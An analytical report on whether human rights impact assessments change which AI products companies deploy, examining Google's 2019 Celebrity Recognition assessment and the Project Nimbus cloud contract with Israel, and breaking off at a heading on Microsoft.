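# Do human rights impact assessments of AI products change what gets deployed?

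## What a human rights impact assessment is, and what would count as changing a deployment

A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is a structured study of how a product, a customer relationship or an entry into a new market may harm people's internationally recognised rights, with recommendations for avoiding the harm. Those rights come mainly from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, two United Nations covenants of 1966 and the core international labour conventions. They include the rights to privacy, a fair trial, health, social security and union membership. Technology companies commission HRIAs of AI products mostly by choice. Public bodies carry out similar studies of the systems they use, sometimes because the law requires it. In both cases, a study changes a deployment only if someone with authority over the product responds by releasing something different or releasing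 nothing.

### The standard behind the assessments

Most human rights impact assessments take their method from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, 31 principles that the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under these principles, every company should respect human rights, whatever its size and wherever it works. *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), the UN's guide to the principles, makes clear that they are not binding law.

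The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights ask companies to carry out human rights due diligence, a continuing process with four steps. The company assesses the harms it may have a part in, acts on the findings, tracks whether its response works, and communicates what it has done. A human rights impact assessment (HRIA) is one way to do the first step. Under Principle 18, the company should do the assessment before a new activity or relationship and before major decisions, and the UN commentary lists a product launch as one such decision. The company should also repeat the assessment, because the risks change.

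The second step determines whether a deployment changes, so Principle 19 requires companies to make someone at the right level responsible for dealing with the harm, and to have budgets, decision-making and oversight that allow a real response. A company can commission an excellent HRIA and still fall short of the standard because nobody with a budget is responsible for acting on the findings. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, applies the same process to AI in its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, which is also voluntary. The guidance adds a policy commitment before the four steps and remedy for victims after them.

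*A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* (2025), by Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), a consultancy that writes many of the technology industry's assessments, divides the usual procedure into seven steps. The assessors set the scope and win the cooperation of the teams that will have to use the findings. They gather documents and test results, then interview staff and outsiders. They go through the list of rights one at a time to identify how the product could harm each, rank those harms, and recommend action. An assessment with "impact" in its name is usually a deeper study that consults the people affected directly, although BSR concedes that those people, such as a product's users, are hard to reach. The result is mostly qualitative, and it can draw on a fairness test or a model evaluation but can't replace one.

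### Judging severity and involvement

A hypothetical product called Shortlist reads job applications and ranks the applicants for an employer. Its assessors find two problems. The first is that Shortlist marks people down for gaps in their work history, which disadvantages parents and people who have been ill, perhaps 200,000 of them a year. The second is that it can identify who has organised a trade union from the wording of an application, and in one country where it is sold, the government jails organisers. This second problem might affect forty people.

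Severity under the Guiding Principles depends on how grave the harm is ("scale"), how many people it affects ("scope"), and whether anyone can undo it ("irremediability"). The work-gap problem affects many people but is partly reversible, since an employer can rerun the ranking and call people back for posts that are still open. The union problem affects few people, but an employer can't take back forty names after giving them to the police. Both can count as severe, because the United Nations guide says that an impact needs only one of the three characteristics to qualify.

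Likelihood also matters, but the authorities weigh it slightly differently. In the United Nations guide, severity is the predominant factor, and probability sometimes helps decide what to address first. BSR adds likelihood to severity and calls the sum salience, and the OECD likewise treats a risk's significance as a function of the two. The choice could matter for Shortlist's forty organisers, because a severe but unlikely harm may rank lower when the scores are added than when severity dominates.

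Guidance disagrees more sharply about whether a company may accept some risks to human rights. The OECD suggests setting "risk-tolerance thresholds". BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) rejects both risk tolerance for human rights and the idea that a product's benefits can cancel out its harms. The disagreement is probably partly about wording, since the OECD's thresholds serve to sort risks and trigger closer checks. But a product team that believes some risk is tolerable can use that belief to justify launching over an assessor's objection, and would need a better reason if it accepted BSR's position. BSR acknowledges that perfect mitigation is impossible and that rights can conflict. For example, a filter that stops a chatbot from repeating slurs may also stop it from explaining why a word is a slur. Several designs may be acceptable in such a conflict, which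 is one reason to expect assessments to recommend safeguards more often than they recommend against deployment.

Severity settles what a company should deal with first. What it must then do depends on how close it stands to the harm, and the Guiding Principles distinguish three positions:

- It causes the harm if its own conduct is enough to produce it. Shortlist's maker uses the program for its own hiring and turns people away for having been ill. It must stop.
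- It contributes if it helps or encourages someone else to do the harm. The maker sells employers a setting that penalises work gaps, knowing whom the setting hits. It must end its own part, press its customers over whatever harm remains, and help to put right the damage.
- It is directly linked if the harm reaches its product only through a business relationship. An employer breaks the contract and uses Shortlist to hunt for union organisers, despite sensible precautions by the maker. The maker owes the victims no remedy, but it must use its leverage, meaning its power to change what the employer does.

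A company without leverage should try to gain some. If it can't, under the United Nations commentary it should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would hurt people. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see change before deciding whether to leave. It has no automatic duty to leave, but if it stays, it should be able to show its continuing efforts and accept the consequences of the relationship.

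The line between contributing to a harm and being linked to it is blurry, and it depends partly on the quality of the company's due diligence. In a flowchart from BSR, a company that would otherwise be only linked to a harm counts as contributing to it if its due diligence was poor. So a maker that ignores an HRIA's warning about union organisers may, at least on paper, bear more responsibility than the contract alone would suggest.

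### HRIA, FRIA, DPIA and internal review

Four kinds of assessment turn up in discussions of AI products, often under each other's names. They differ most in who can refuse permission.

| Assessment | Who does it | When | Who sees it | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights impact assessment (HRIA) | A company, usually by choice and often through a consultancy | Ideally before a launch or contract; sometimes years after | The company, and the public if the company publishes | The company's own management |
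| Fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) | Certain deployers of high-risk systems, under Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Before first use | The deployer; the market surveillance authority receives the results | The deployer; Article 27 contains no approval step |
| Data protection impact assessment (DPIA) | The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, under EU and UK law | Before high-risk processing | The organisation, and the data protection regulator in some cases | The organisation, and the regulator, which can order a halt |
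| Internal AI review | A company, under its own rules | Whenever those rules say, typically before release | Company staff | Whomever the company has given that power, if anyone |

Under the AI Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work, and a provider is one that develops the system or puts it on the market. An employer using Shortlist would be a deployer, and the maker of Shortlist would be a provider. A high-risk system is one used for a purpose the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, credit or policing. The market surveillance authority is the national regulator that enforces the Act.

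The DPIA is the strictest of the four. If it shows that a high risk would remain despite the planned safeguards, the organisation must consult the regulator before it starts processing the data. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) gives two examples of how data protection law is enforced. In 2022 the Danish regulator suspended Chromebooks and Google Workspace in Helsingør's primary schools because nobody had dealt with the risk that pupils' personal data would pass to Google. Spain's football league was fined for allegedly putting biometric identification into stadiums without a prior DPIA. The league disputed the fine, arguing that it wasn't the one processing the data. Because a DPIA starts from the use of personal data, it can miss harms that don't arise from that use.

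Internal AI reviews vary the most. Companies typically check a product against their own AI principles or a ready-made list of risks, and BSR argues that reviewers who work only from such a list are more likely to miss harms that nobody has written down yet. An internal review can still affect what gets sold. The OECD suggests a short questionnaire for every new system, a deeper study of any that look dangerous, and a rule that staff must investigate a high-risk sale further before approving it. That rule creates a point at which the company can reject the sale. Published policies are often vaguer about when a review can stop a deployment. In its Global Human Rights Statement, Microsoft reports HRIAs of the company as a whole, of products and of particular countries, and promises to act on the findings and track the results, but its account of that process names no person or committee with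 the power to hold back a launch.

### Five levels of outcome

"Changed what got deployed" can mean anything from a cancelled product to a paragraph in a sustainability report, so the scale below ranks these outcomes in five levels, strongest first.

| Outcome level | Test |
|---|---|
| Blocked or withdrawn | The product, feature or contract never started, or it has ended. |
| Restricted | It goes ahead for fewer customers, fewer uses or fewer places. |
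| Modified | It reaches everyone it was meant for, with a safeguard that an outsider could point to. |
| Promised only | The company has announced a change, and nothing shows that it happened. |
| No change found | The record contains neither a change nor a promise of one. |

The outcome is "modified" if Shortlist's maker deletes the work-gap setting, and "restricted" if it stops selling the product in the country that jails organisers. A new committee or a statement of principles counts as "promised only" until it leads to a change in the product or the contract. Delays are harder to classify. The fairest approach is to give a delay the level that applied while it lasted, and to judge the version that is eventually released separately. For example, a launch held back only in Europe is "restricted".

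The scale measures only what happened to the product. "No change found" could mean that the company ignored good advice, that the product needed no fixing, or that nobody announced the fix. A high level counts in the assessment's favor only if there is some reason to think the assessment caused the change.

### Proving that the assessment made the difference

If the work-gap setting disappears two months after the HRIA, the assessors may have persuaded the product team, but the change may also have had another cause. A large customer may have complained, a newspaper may have been asking questions, the company's lawyers may have noticed a discrimination suit against a competitor, or an engineer may have removed the setting because hardly anyone used it. Assessments tend to arrive when a product is already controversial, which is when these other pressures are strongest. A company may also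 commission an HRIA after it has privately decided what to do, in which case the recommendations match the outcome without having influenced it.

The other difficulty is that the public cases are unrepresentative. A team that drops an idea after an early warning has no launch to explain and no reason to publish anything, so the most complete successes never become public. This makes assessments look less effective than they are. Companies also choose which assessments to release, and presumably prefer the ones that reflect well on them, which makes assessments look more effective than they are. Nobody knows how large either effect is.

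The Guiding Principles allow companies to withhold parts of their assessments. Under Principle 21, companies whose work carries severe risks should report formally, with enough information for outsiders to judge their response. The United Nations guide adds that a company need not disclose every issue its assessments identify, and that it may cite confidentiality, but not as a blanket excuse. According to BSR, it and others had done many stand-alone assessments of AI for companies as of February 2025, and none had been published in full. The UN human rights office has since recommended publication, according to the CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights found that the harm done by governments' AI systems has largely been analyzed only after it occurred. By then, an assessment can lead a government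 to fix or withdraw a system, but it is too late to prevent the launch.

Some evidence can better show whether an assessment caused a change. Dated drafts can show that the work-gap setting was in the plan before the assessors wrote and gone afterwards. A close match between a recommendation and a later change also helps if the recommendation was specific. Almost any update would match "improve fairness", so a match with "remove the work-gap setting for all customers" is better evidence, especially if nobody else was asking for that change. Internal documents, whether leaked by an employee or released by order of a court or parliament, are stronger than either because they can contain the reasons managers gave at the time, including evidence that they made the decision before the assessment.

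Regulators' records are the easiest evidence to rely on because they include a date, an official reason and usually a named defect. However, they often don't show whether an assessment's findings changed a deployment. When a regulator halts a product because it has no DPIA, the legal duty to assess has had an effect, but nobody has yet learned anything from an assessment.

Showing that a company disregarded advice is much easier than showing that it followed it, because the advice and the unchanged product are nearly enough evidence. If the product did change, someone has to rule out other causes, such as customer demands, press coverage, legal advice or routine engineering cleanup. Leaks probably add to the imbalance, because employees have more reason to leak a warning that managers dismissed than one they quietly followed.

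## Google's celebrity recognition tool, 2019: an assessment made during development

Celebrity Recognition was a Google service that identified actors and athletes in photographs and video. On 30 October 2019, Google began offering it to film, television and sports companies and released a summary of a human rights impact assessment. BSR had carried out the assessment while Google was still developing the product, as the UN Guiding Principles recommend. The contract terms from launch day are still available, so outsiders can compare much of BSR's advice with what customers had to accept.

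### The product and why Google had it assessed

Media companies own far more footage than their staff can watch. Barnes and Schwartz (2019), two Google product managers, announced the tool in *Celebrity Recognition now available to approved media & entertainment customers*. They described video as almost impossible to search unless somebody pays for slow tagging by hand. Customers sent Google a picture or a video through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Google's software detected the faces and compared each with a gallery of thousands of celebrities. For each match, it returned the person's name and the position of the face, and for video also the times the face was on screen. A sports broadcaster could use it to find every shot of one player in decades of matches.

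Google had published its AI Principles in 2018, including a promise not to build AI that violates human rights, and had started to review new products against them. Google's *Respecting rights* describes celebrity recognition as a sensitive area and the HRIA as a way to make sure the company kept to those principles.

The four-page summary of BSR's *Google Celebrity Recognition API Human Rights Assessment* (2019) describes several risks of identifying celebrities in footage. There is no agreed definition of a celebrity, and a loose one could include children. Famous people attract harassment on a scale that most private individuals never face, and labelled footage makes it easier to produce hateful or fake material about them. BSR considered the tool safer for mainstream film than for news, user-generated video or closed-circuit television. It also worried that governments, once they knew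 a broadcaster could find every appearance of an actor, might order it to blur or delete politically active actors, or ask where an actor had been.

### BSR's recommendations and Google's responses

For most of its recommendations, BSR reports what Google "intends" to do. A stated intention alone would count as "promised only", so each one needs checking against the contract, the launch announcement and the product's documentation.

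BSR wanted contract terms that limited the content customers could analyze and dealt with copyright, hate speech, child rights, surveillance and censorship. Google intended to allow only professionally filmed material that the customer owned or had adequate consent to use, and to rely on its existing acceptable use policies for the rest. Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2019), dated the day of the launch, included that rule and banned any surveillance-based purpose. This counts as "restricted" because it ruled out whole kinds of use, but it was less than BSR had asked for. The celebrity clause doesn't mention censorship, so a broadcaster that used the tool to erase a dissident actor from its own archive would not obviously have breached it. The clause also didn't exclude news footage, which is professionally filmed, although BSR had put news among the riskier kinds of content.

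BSR advised Google to count as celebrities only people who had actively and deliberately sought a role in public life. Google proposed people whose primary profession involves voluntarily being the subject of public media attention. By the launch, Barnes and Schwartz were describing celebrities as actors and athletes who earn their living mainly by appearing on television or in films. That is narrower than BSR's wording, which would seem to include politicians. Google also prevented customers from adding anyone to the list, even for private use. This was probably the most important safeguard, and BSR's summary doesn't recommend it. The outcome is again "restricted", since customers could not search for anyone who wasn't on the list. The published criteria set no minimum age, so a child actor would appear to meet them, but Google also had unpublished criteria, one of which may have dealt with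 children.

Google accepted the third recommendation, an opt-out, apparently unchanged. It put a request form in the product's documentation, and one request covered both photographs and video. This counts as "modified", because the tool still reached every customer it was meant for. The opt-out is fairly weak protection for what BSR called informed consent, since a celebrity had to know the tool existed before asking to be removed. Google built the gallery from licensed images, but a licence to use a photograph doesn't necessarily mean that the person in it agreed to facial recognition.

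BSR also recommended a process for deciding who could buy the tool, and offered Google several ways to run it. Google planned to sell only to entertainment, media and sports companies that declared an acceptable use and agreed to analyze only professionally filmed media. Staff from several departments would oversee the decisions. At launch, Barnes and Schwartz confirmed that applicants had to pass a manual review. Because this requirement limited who could buy the tool, this report classifies the outcome as "restricted".

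The last recommendation concerned what happens after a customer gets access. BSR advised regular feedback sessions about real uses and possible misuses, along with guidance and training for customers, because it found that Google has little insight into how customers use the tool and would struggle to notice a breach of the terms. BSR records no reply from Google to any of this. *Google's Human Rights by Design* (Allison-Hope, Darnton and Lee, 2019), BSR's post about the launch, lists the other four recommendations as adopted and omits this one. The documentation later included a form for reporting misuse, which depends on somebody outside Google noticing the problem. The level here is "no change found". The gap is significant because the content limits rely on customers obeying a contract that Google could barely monitor. Following this advice would probably also have taken the most staff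 time, for as long as the product was on sale.

Taken as a whole, the case is "restricted".

### After the launch

The contract limits in Google Cloud's *Service Specific Terms* (2020), from March of that year, are essentially the same as the originals. In July 2026, Google Cloud's *Service Terms* still restricted customers to celebrities and professionally filmed media and prohibited surveillance, but they no longer defined a celebrity. Google may have removed the definition in June 2023, when Google Cloud logged an update to the celebrity terms without describing it. The removal made little practical difference while Google controlled the list, because customers couldn't add a face however the contract defined "celebrities". But it also removed a written commitment that would have made it awkward for Google to add politicians itself.

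Google also kept access limited. In September 2025, Google Cloud's application form still restricted the tool to media and entertainment companies and partners they had approved, and Google granted access one project at a time.

By then Google was closing the product. On 16 September 2024, Google Cloud announced that it would shut down the photograph version a year later. Google Cloud's *Video Intelligence API Deprecations* gives the same two dates for the video version. Google gave no reason in either place. It retired an unrelated text-reading product on the same schedule, so the closure looks more like routine product retirement than a response to concerns about celebrities' rights. "Restricted" remains the right level for what BSR might have influenced, because nothing connects its assessment with the closure, which Google announced almost five years later. A strict reading of the scale,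 however, would now put Celebrity Recognition under "blocked or withdrawn".

Google Cloud's instructions for customers, *Celebrity recognition*, were still online in August 2026 with the application and opt-out forms, nearly a year after the tool's shutdown date. Documentation like this is decent evidence that Google designed a safeguard, but poor evidence that anyone was operating it. The number of customers refused or celebrities removed would be much better evidence, but neither the launch announcement nor the instructions give it.

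In September 2027, Google will shut down the entire video service that included the celebrity feature. It recommends that customers move to Gemini, its family of general-purpose AI models. BSR's 2019 assessment did not cover those models, and the surviving celebrity clause names only the two older services.

Google's restrictions also applied only to its own product. BSR warned that other providers without the same controls might serve the customers Google turned away, and that the same human rights violations might happen anyway. It therefore called for shared industry principles and suggested that regulation might be needed. A buyer who wanted to find politicians in old footage did have other options. Cloudinary, which offers Amazon's celebrity detection as an add-on to its own image service, advertises that it recognizes people from business and politics as well as entertainment and sport.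 Microsoft's *Azure Video Indexer face recognition* describes a database of about a million faces, drawn partly from Wikipedia and from LinkedIn's top influencers, although Microsoft required customers to get approval. It is not known whether anyone Google refused turned to another provider.

### How much the assessment decided

Barnes and Schwartz credited BSR with an essential role in shaping both the tool and the policies around it. Allison-Hope and colleagues wrote that Google had built BSR's advice into key elements of the product. Google and BSR both had an interest in presenting the work this way. Google paid for the study, although BSR kept editorial control, and BSR had reason to keep Google as a client. It later advised Google on Project Nimbus, the company's contract with Israel. BSR's summary says that the work led to a product with a "lower" human rights risk profile, while the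 launch-day post says "significantly lower". Neither document describes the design Google had in mind before BSR started, so the final product can't be compared with it.

The contract defines celebrities in exactly the words that appear in BSR's summary, but this does not show that Google took the definition from BSR's recommendation. BSR used those words to describe Google's plan and worded its own recommendation differently. The match shows that BSR reported the plan accurately, not whether Google already had it.

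The restriction to media companies is also hard to attribute to the assessment. Google hired BSR to study facial recognition in the media and entertainment industry, so it had apparently chosen its market before BSR wrote anything. The assessment more plausibly led to the approval process that enforced the restriction. But the summary omits the options BSR proposed, so without the full report, outsiders can't tell whether Google picked a demanding one or the easiest.

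BSR noted that a celebrity recognition product may identify some groups, such as people of one race, more accurately than others. It could not check whether Google's tool did, because Google left performance data to a separate review. If the tool had regularly confused Black actors with one another, none of the four safeguards Google adopted would have fixed the problem.

Google had also made the biggest decision before the assessment. In December 2018, it announced that its cloud business would not offer general-purpose facial recognition "before working through important technology and policy questions". A general-purpose tool is one that customers could use on ordinary people's faces, not only on those of a fixed list of celebrities. Google attributed the decision to reviews under its own AI Principles, and VentureBeat's *Google says it has completed more than 100 ethical reviews of AI*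 lists it among the results of that process. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) says that the company held to the decision despite potential business. On the scale, this would be "blocked", at least for the time being, but the credit belongs to an internal AI review, not to BSR's HRIA. Outside pressure may have helped. When the ACLU (2018), an American civil liberties organization, welcomed the announcement, it contrasted Google with companies trying to sell face surveillance to police and immigration authorities.

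This matters for the celebrity tool because letting customers add their own faces would have made it general-purpose facial recognition. Barnes and Schwartz gave almost the same reason for the closed list, writing that it ensured the feature "can't be expanded to behave more generally". Google would therefore probably have kept the list closed even without BSR's advice.

It is less clear whether BSR had a chance to stop the product. Google's *AI Principles review process* describes reviewers first deciding whether to pursue an application and then adjusting it, if necessary with advice from outside human rights experts. If Google followed that order here, it had already decided to build the tool when BSR advised on how to build it. But Google has also written that it approached BSR before creating the tool, which would have given BSR more opportunity to advise against building it. None of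 the recommendations in the summary is against launching.

BSR's most likely contributions are the opt-out, the manual approval of customers, and perhaps a stricter definition of celebrity than Google would have written alone. These are real changes, and BSR suggested them early enough for Google to build them in. They probably also cost Google little. Film studios don't need to run closed-circuit television footage through a celebrity recognition tool, so Google could refuse that use without losing the customers it built the product for.

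## Google's Project Nimbus contract with Israel: advice given before signing and not followed

Project Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing and AI services to the Israeli government, including its military. Cloud computing lets a customer store its data and run its software in the supplier's data centres. Google's part includes tools for storing and analyzing large datasets, software that detects objects in images and video, and ordinary office products such as videoconferencing. BSR also advised Google on this sale, before Google signed. It asked Google to withhold AI from the customer that Google expected to pay the most, so this advice threatened a large sale, unlike its advice on Celebrity Recognition.

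### How Google came to sign

In December 2020, while Google was preparing its bid, company lawyer Edward du Boulay told executives in an email that if Google won, it would have to accept a "non negotiable contract on terms favourable to the government". Israel could change the contract unilaterally, and Google would have almost no ability to sue over breaches of the rules on permitted use. The email became public in The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google’s Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024).

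In January 2021, Google's lawyers, policy staff and outside consultants assessed the deal for the company's leaders and warned that customers such as Israel's Ministry of Defense and its domestic intelligence service, Shin Bet, might use Google's cloud for human rights violations, including in the West Bank. BSR gave its advice in the same period. The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* reports that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, was to personally approve the contract and accept these risks before Google submitted its offer. Israel chose Google and Amazon that April.

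Google had strong commercial reasons to go ahead. It expected $525 million from the Ministry of Defense between 2021 and 2028, compared with $208 million from the rest of the central government, according to The New York Times' *Google worried Israeli contract could enable human rights violations*. It also hoped a data centre in Israel would attract banks and private companies. Its cloud business was then much smaller than Amazon's or Microsoft's, and Nimbus gave it credibility with other military and intelligence customers.

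### What leaked and what Israel published

Neither Google nor BSR has published the Nimbus assessment, so outsiders know the advice only from leaks. Most of what they know about the final contract also comes from leaks, chiefly those reported in an October 2025 joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and The Guardian, which The Wire republished.

| Document | How outsiders know its contents |
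|---|---|
| Google lawyer's email, December 2020 | Leaked |
| BSR's advice, early 2021 | Only through Google's leaked internal documents |
| Google's risk report before the bid, January 2021 | Leaked |
| Google's follow-up report after it won | Leaked |
| Israel's 63-page overview of the contract | Published on the government's contracting portal |
| The "Adjusted Terms of Service" for Nimbus | Confidential, according to Israel's Finance Ministry |
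| The final contract and Finance Ministry documents about it | Leaked |

The leaks come from both parties to the contract and mostly agree with each other and with the overview that Israel published, so they are fairly strong evidence about the terms. They are weaker evidence about BSR's assessment, because journalists have reported Google's account of the advice and not BSR's own text. BSR may have made other recommendations, perhaps even one against bidding, that have not been reported.

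### BSR's three recommendations

BSR advised Google not to let the Israeli military and other sensitive customers buy or use its AI and machine learning tools. The New York Times reported that Google had imposed that restriction in other countries. But according to the overview that Israel published, the government may use any service in the supplier's catalogue in any way. Before the bid, Google's own staff had acknowledged that the company could not restrict which services and information the government, specifically including the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, moved to the cloud.

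By 2022, Google had made its full set of cloud AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the ministry. After the Hamas attacks of October 2023, Google employees rushed to give the military greater access to AI, according to The Washington Post's *Google helped Israeli military contractor with AI, whistleblower alleges* (2026). One of them warned colleagues that Israel might turn to Amazon if Google didn't approve the ministry's requests. The outcome for this recommendation is "no change found".

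BSR also worried that Google would have little understanding of how its Israeli customers used the technology, and recommended due diligence to make sure they used it as intended. Google's staff also predicted "very limited visibility". In September 2024 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, sent Google a letter, *Transparency in Due Diligence and Risk Assessment for Project Nimbus*, asking what checks it had made before and after signing and whether it had consulted Palestinians. Google repeatedly promised to respond, but more than a year and a half later EFF had seen no meaningful action. Google could be checking in private, though it's hard to see how it would do so under these terms. The level is again "no change found".

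BSR's remaining recommendation was to write Google's AI principles into the contract, which would have barred Israel from using Nimbus for surveillance, for weapons or to harm people. Google's staff separately urged the company to secure "additional assurances" against human rights violations. Israel did not add the principles, but according to The New York Times, it told Google that the company could suspend customers who broke Google's terms of service or acceptable use policy.

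The later leak contradicts this. According to the investigation that The Wire republished, the final contract bars Google from cutting off or restricting Israel's access, even if Israel's use breaches Google's terms. Google would face legal action and heavy financial penalties if it did so. Shortly after the award, a Finance Ministry lawyer also told reporters that the tender did not allow the companies to terminate service.

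A final contract should normally outweigh one party's internal account of the negotiations, but the two might still be compatible. Under the published overview, only the "adjusted" terms of service apply to Nimbus, so Google could have a right to suspend customers for breaking Israel's version of the terms but not for breaking Google's own. Outsiders can't check this while the adjusted terms remain secret. If Google has a usable right of suspension, the outcome might just qualify as "modified". On present evidence, "no change found" fits better for this recommendation and the case as a whole.

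### Google's defence

Google says that Nimbus is for ministries that agree to follow its terms of service and acceptable use policy, and that the work isn't directed at highly sensitive, classified or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence. Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, told employees much the same in October 2024.

The claim about the terms of service conflicts with Israel's published overview, and a Google spokesperson declined to discuss that clause when The Intercept asked. Israel seems to have accepted the acceptable use policy, which forbids violating other people's legal rights. But after winning the contract, Google's staff treated the policy mainly as protection against illegal content and computer viruses. They saw a "relatively low risk" of a breach, because a government shouldn't be posting harmful content. They also noted that where Google's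 terms conflicted with Israel's requirements, the interpretation most favourable to the customer would apply. And since Nimbus falls under Israeli jurisdiction alone, Google would probably struggle to prove that a use permitted by Israeli law had violated anyone's legal rights, even if that use breached international law.

The claim about military work is partly right. According to Google's internal documents, Nimbus covers only unclassified work for the Ministry of Defense and Shin Bet, while a separate contract, code-named Natrolite, covers classified work. Google did not answer questions about its part in Natrolite. But unclassified work can still be military, and Google expected more money from the ministry than from any other Nimbus customer. The phrase "not directed at" also states a purpose rather than a limit. Israel's terms for the Nimbus marketplace, where agencies get other companies'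 software through Google, let agencies move even vital, highly sensitive systems there.

Israel Aerospace Industries, a state-owned arms maker, is also a Nimbus customer. When The Intercept asked how sales to weapons manufacturers were consistent with Google's account, a spokesperson repeated the company's usual statement and added that Google would not design or deploy AI as weapons or for mass surveillance. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reproduced her reply.

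A case from July 2024 raised doubts about that assurance. Someone with an Israeli military email address asked Google for help making Gemini better at identifying drones, armored vehicles and soldiers in aerial footage. Google's support staff offered suggestions and ran tests. According to The Washington Post, a former employee complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that this broke the company's AI principles. Google replied that it had answered a general question, and that the account spent less than a couple of hundred dollars a month on AI, too little for any "meaningful" use.

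That reply is less reassuring given Google's prices. The Post noted that a separate Google service charged 15 cents a minute to track objects in video, after 1,000 free minutes. At that price, $200 would cover about 22 more hours of footage. Still, the complaint cites no specific evidence that anyone used the results in Gaza, and it isn't clear that the account came under Nimbus.

### Why later due diligence had little to act on

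A company that sells a risky product can normally watch for misuse, then warn the customer, restrict the service or end it. The reported Nimbus terms gave Google too little information about what Israel was doing with the service, and too limited a right to respond, to do this.

Google would have little direct view of how Israel used its services. The company agreed to form a team of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with Google. A human rights reviewer elsewhere in the company would therefore have no access to that information.

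Foreign investigators would have trouble filling the gap. The contract required Google to notify Israel of foreign government requests for data and to resist them. According to the leaked Finance Ministry documents, if a foreign court ordered Google to hand over data and forbade it to tell Israel, the company was to send Israel a payment based on the dialling code of the court's country, such as 1,000 shekels for the United States (+1) or 3,900 for Italy (+39). Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong" and did not answer when asked whether it had ever used the code.

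Google would have few options even if it had proof of abuse. Microsoft, under separate contracts, withdrew some services from an Israeli military unit in September 2025 after press revelations, but Google's contract apparently prohibited that response. Waiting for the contract to expire may not help much either, because Israel can extend it to as long as 23 years, and Google's staff saw only a "limited ability" to walk away.

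León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a lawyer who reviewed parts of the leaked report, argues in the Asser Institute's *Google skips due diligence for cloud services to Israel* that accepting this lack of visibility contradicts the whole idea of due diligence. He is right about tracking, which the UN Guiding Principles require. But the assessment did not fail, because Google knew about the problem before it signed. Its staff and consultants had identified the main risks, and Google still had leverage because it could withdraw its bid.

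Advice to sell with safeguards needs a fallback in case the buyer refuses them. BSR's advice may have lacked one, since the leaked accounts don't mention it. Withholding AI and adding the principles both required changes to the contract, which du Boulay had already told executives Google could not negotiate. He may have overstated this, since Israel apparently made at least one concession. But Google and Amazon reportedly beat Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept Israel's controls, so following BSR's advice in full would probably have meant not bidding, or losing.

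If Google had refused the contract, Israel's military would probably have bought its AI elsewhere. The Guardian reported in November 2026 that the military had moved 3.5 million photographs to Amazon's cloud for facial recognition of Palestinians, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Israeli army uploads Palestinian photos to Amazon for facial recognition*. A refusal might therefore have done little to protect Palestinians, but it would have changed what Google deployed and kept Google from having a part in any abuse.

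### The weapons pledge and the events of 2026

Google has since changed the principles that BSR wanted in the contract. It had adopted them after employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analyzing drone footage. They included the promise on human rights and ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025, Google dropped all three commitments and promised instead to use oversight and due diligence to align its work with "user goals, social responsibility", international law and human rights. It said it made the change because democratically elected governments needed help to keep up in the global competition over AI.

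The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) describes the remaining reference to human rights as almost meaningless. EFF argues that the new text still obliges Google to assess foreseeable risks and monitor them for as long as a system is in use. However, Google no longer names any use that it must refuse.

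Google removed its old pledges almost four years after the award, so their removal can't explain why it set BSR's advice aside. The pledges were in force when Google made its AI tools available to the Ministry of Defense, and they did not prevent it. Their removal matters more for later cases. The complaint about the drone footage, for example, relies on the 2024 wording, and anyone filing a similar complaint about conduct today would have much less to cite.

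In 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". As with Nimbus, it stated limits without keeping the power to enforce them. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that, according to the agreement, nobody should use the technology for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan that these limits don't bind the Pentagon. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, objected publicly that Google could not veto uses and had committed to changing its safety filters at the government's request.

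Investors tried to find out how much control the company still had. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation Pursuant to Rule 14a-6(g)* (2026), Zevin Asset Management urged shareholders of Alphabet, Google's parent, to demand a report on gaps in the company's oversight of customer data, citing Nimbus among its examples. Zevin also noted that Alphabet had removed language about civil and human rights from the charters of the board committees that oversee risk. Nolan's *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (2026) reported that Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed the proposal. Alphabet (2026) recommended a vote against it.

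The proposal received 6.01% of the vote on 5 June. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of the votes, so it could not pass without their support. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026) estimates support at only 18.5% even when the founders' and other insiders' special shares are excluded.

In October 2026, a group of DeepMind employees resigned over sales of AI for military use, according to ynet's *Google deepens its ties with the military, and its AI researchers leave in protest* (2026, in Hebrew). They complained that Google had too little oversight of how customers used its systems. BSR's consultants had told the company something similar before it signed Nimbus.

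## Microsoft: police customers in the United States and a military customer in Israel

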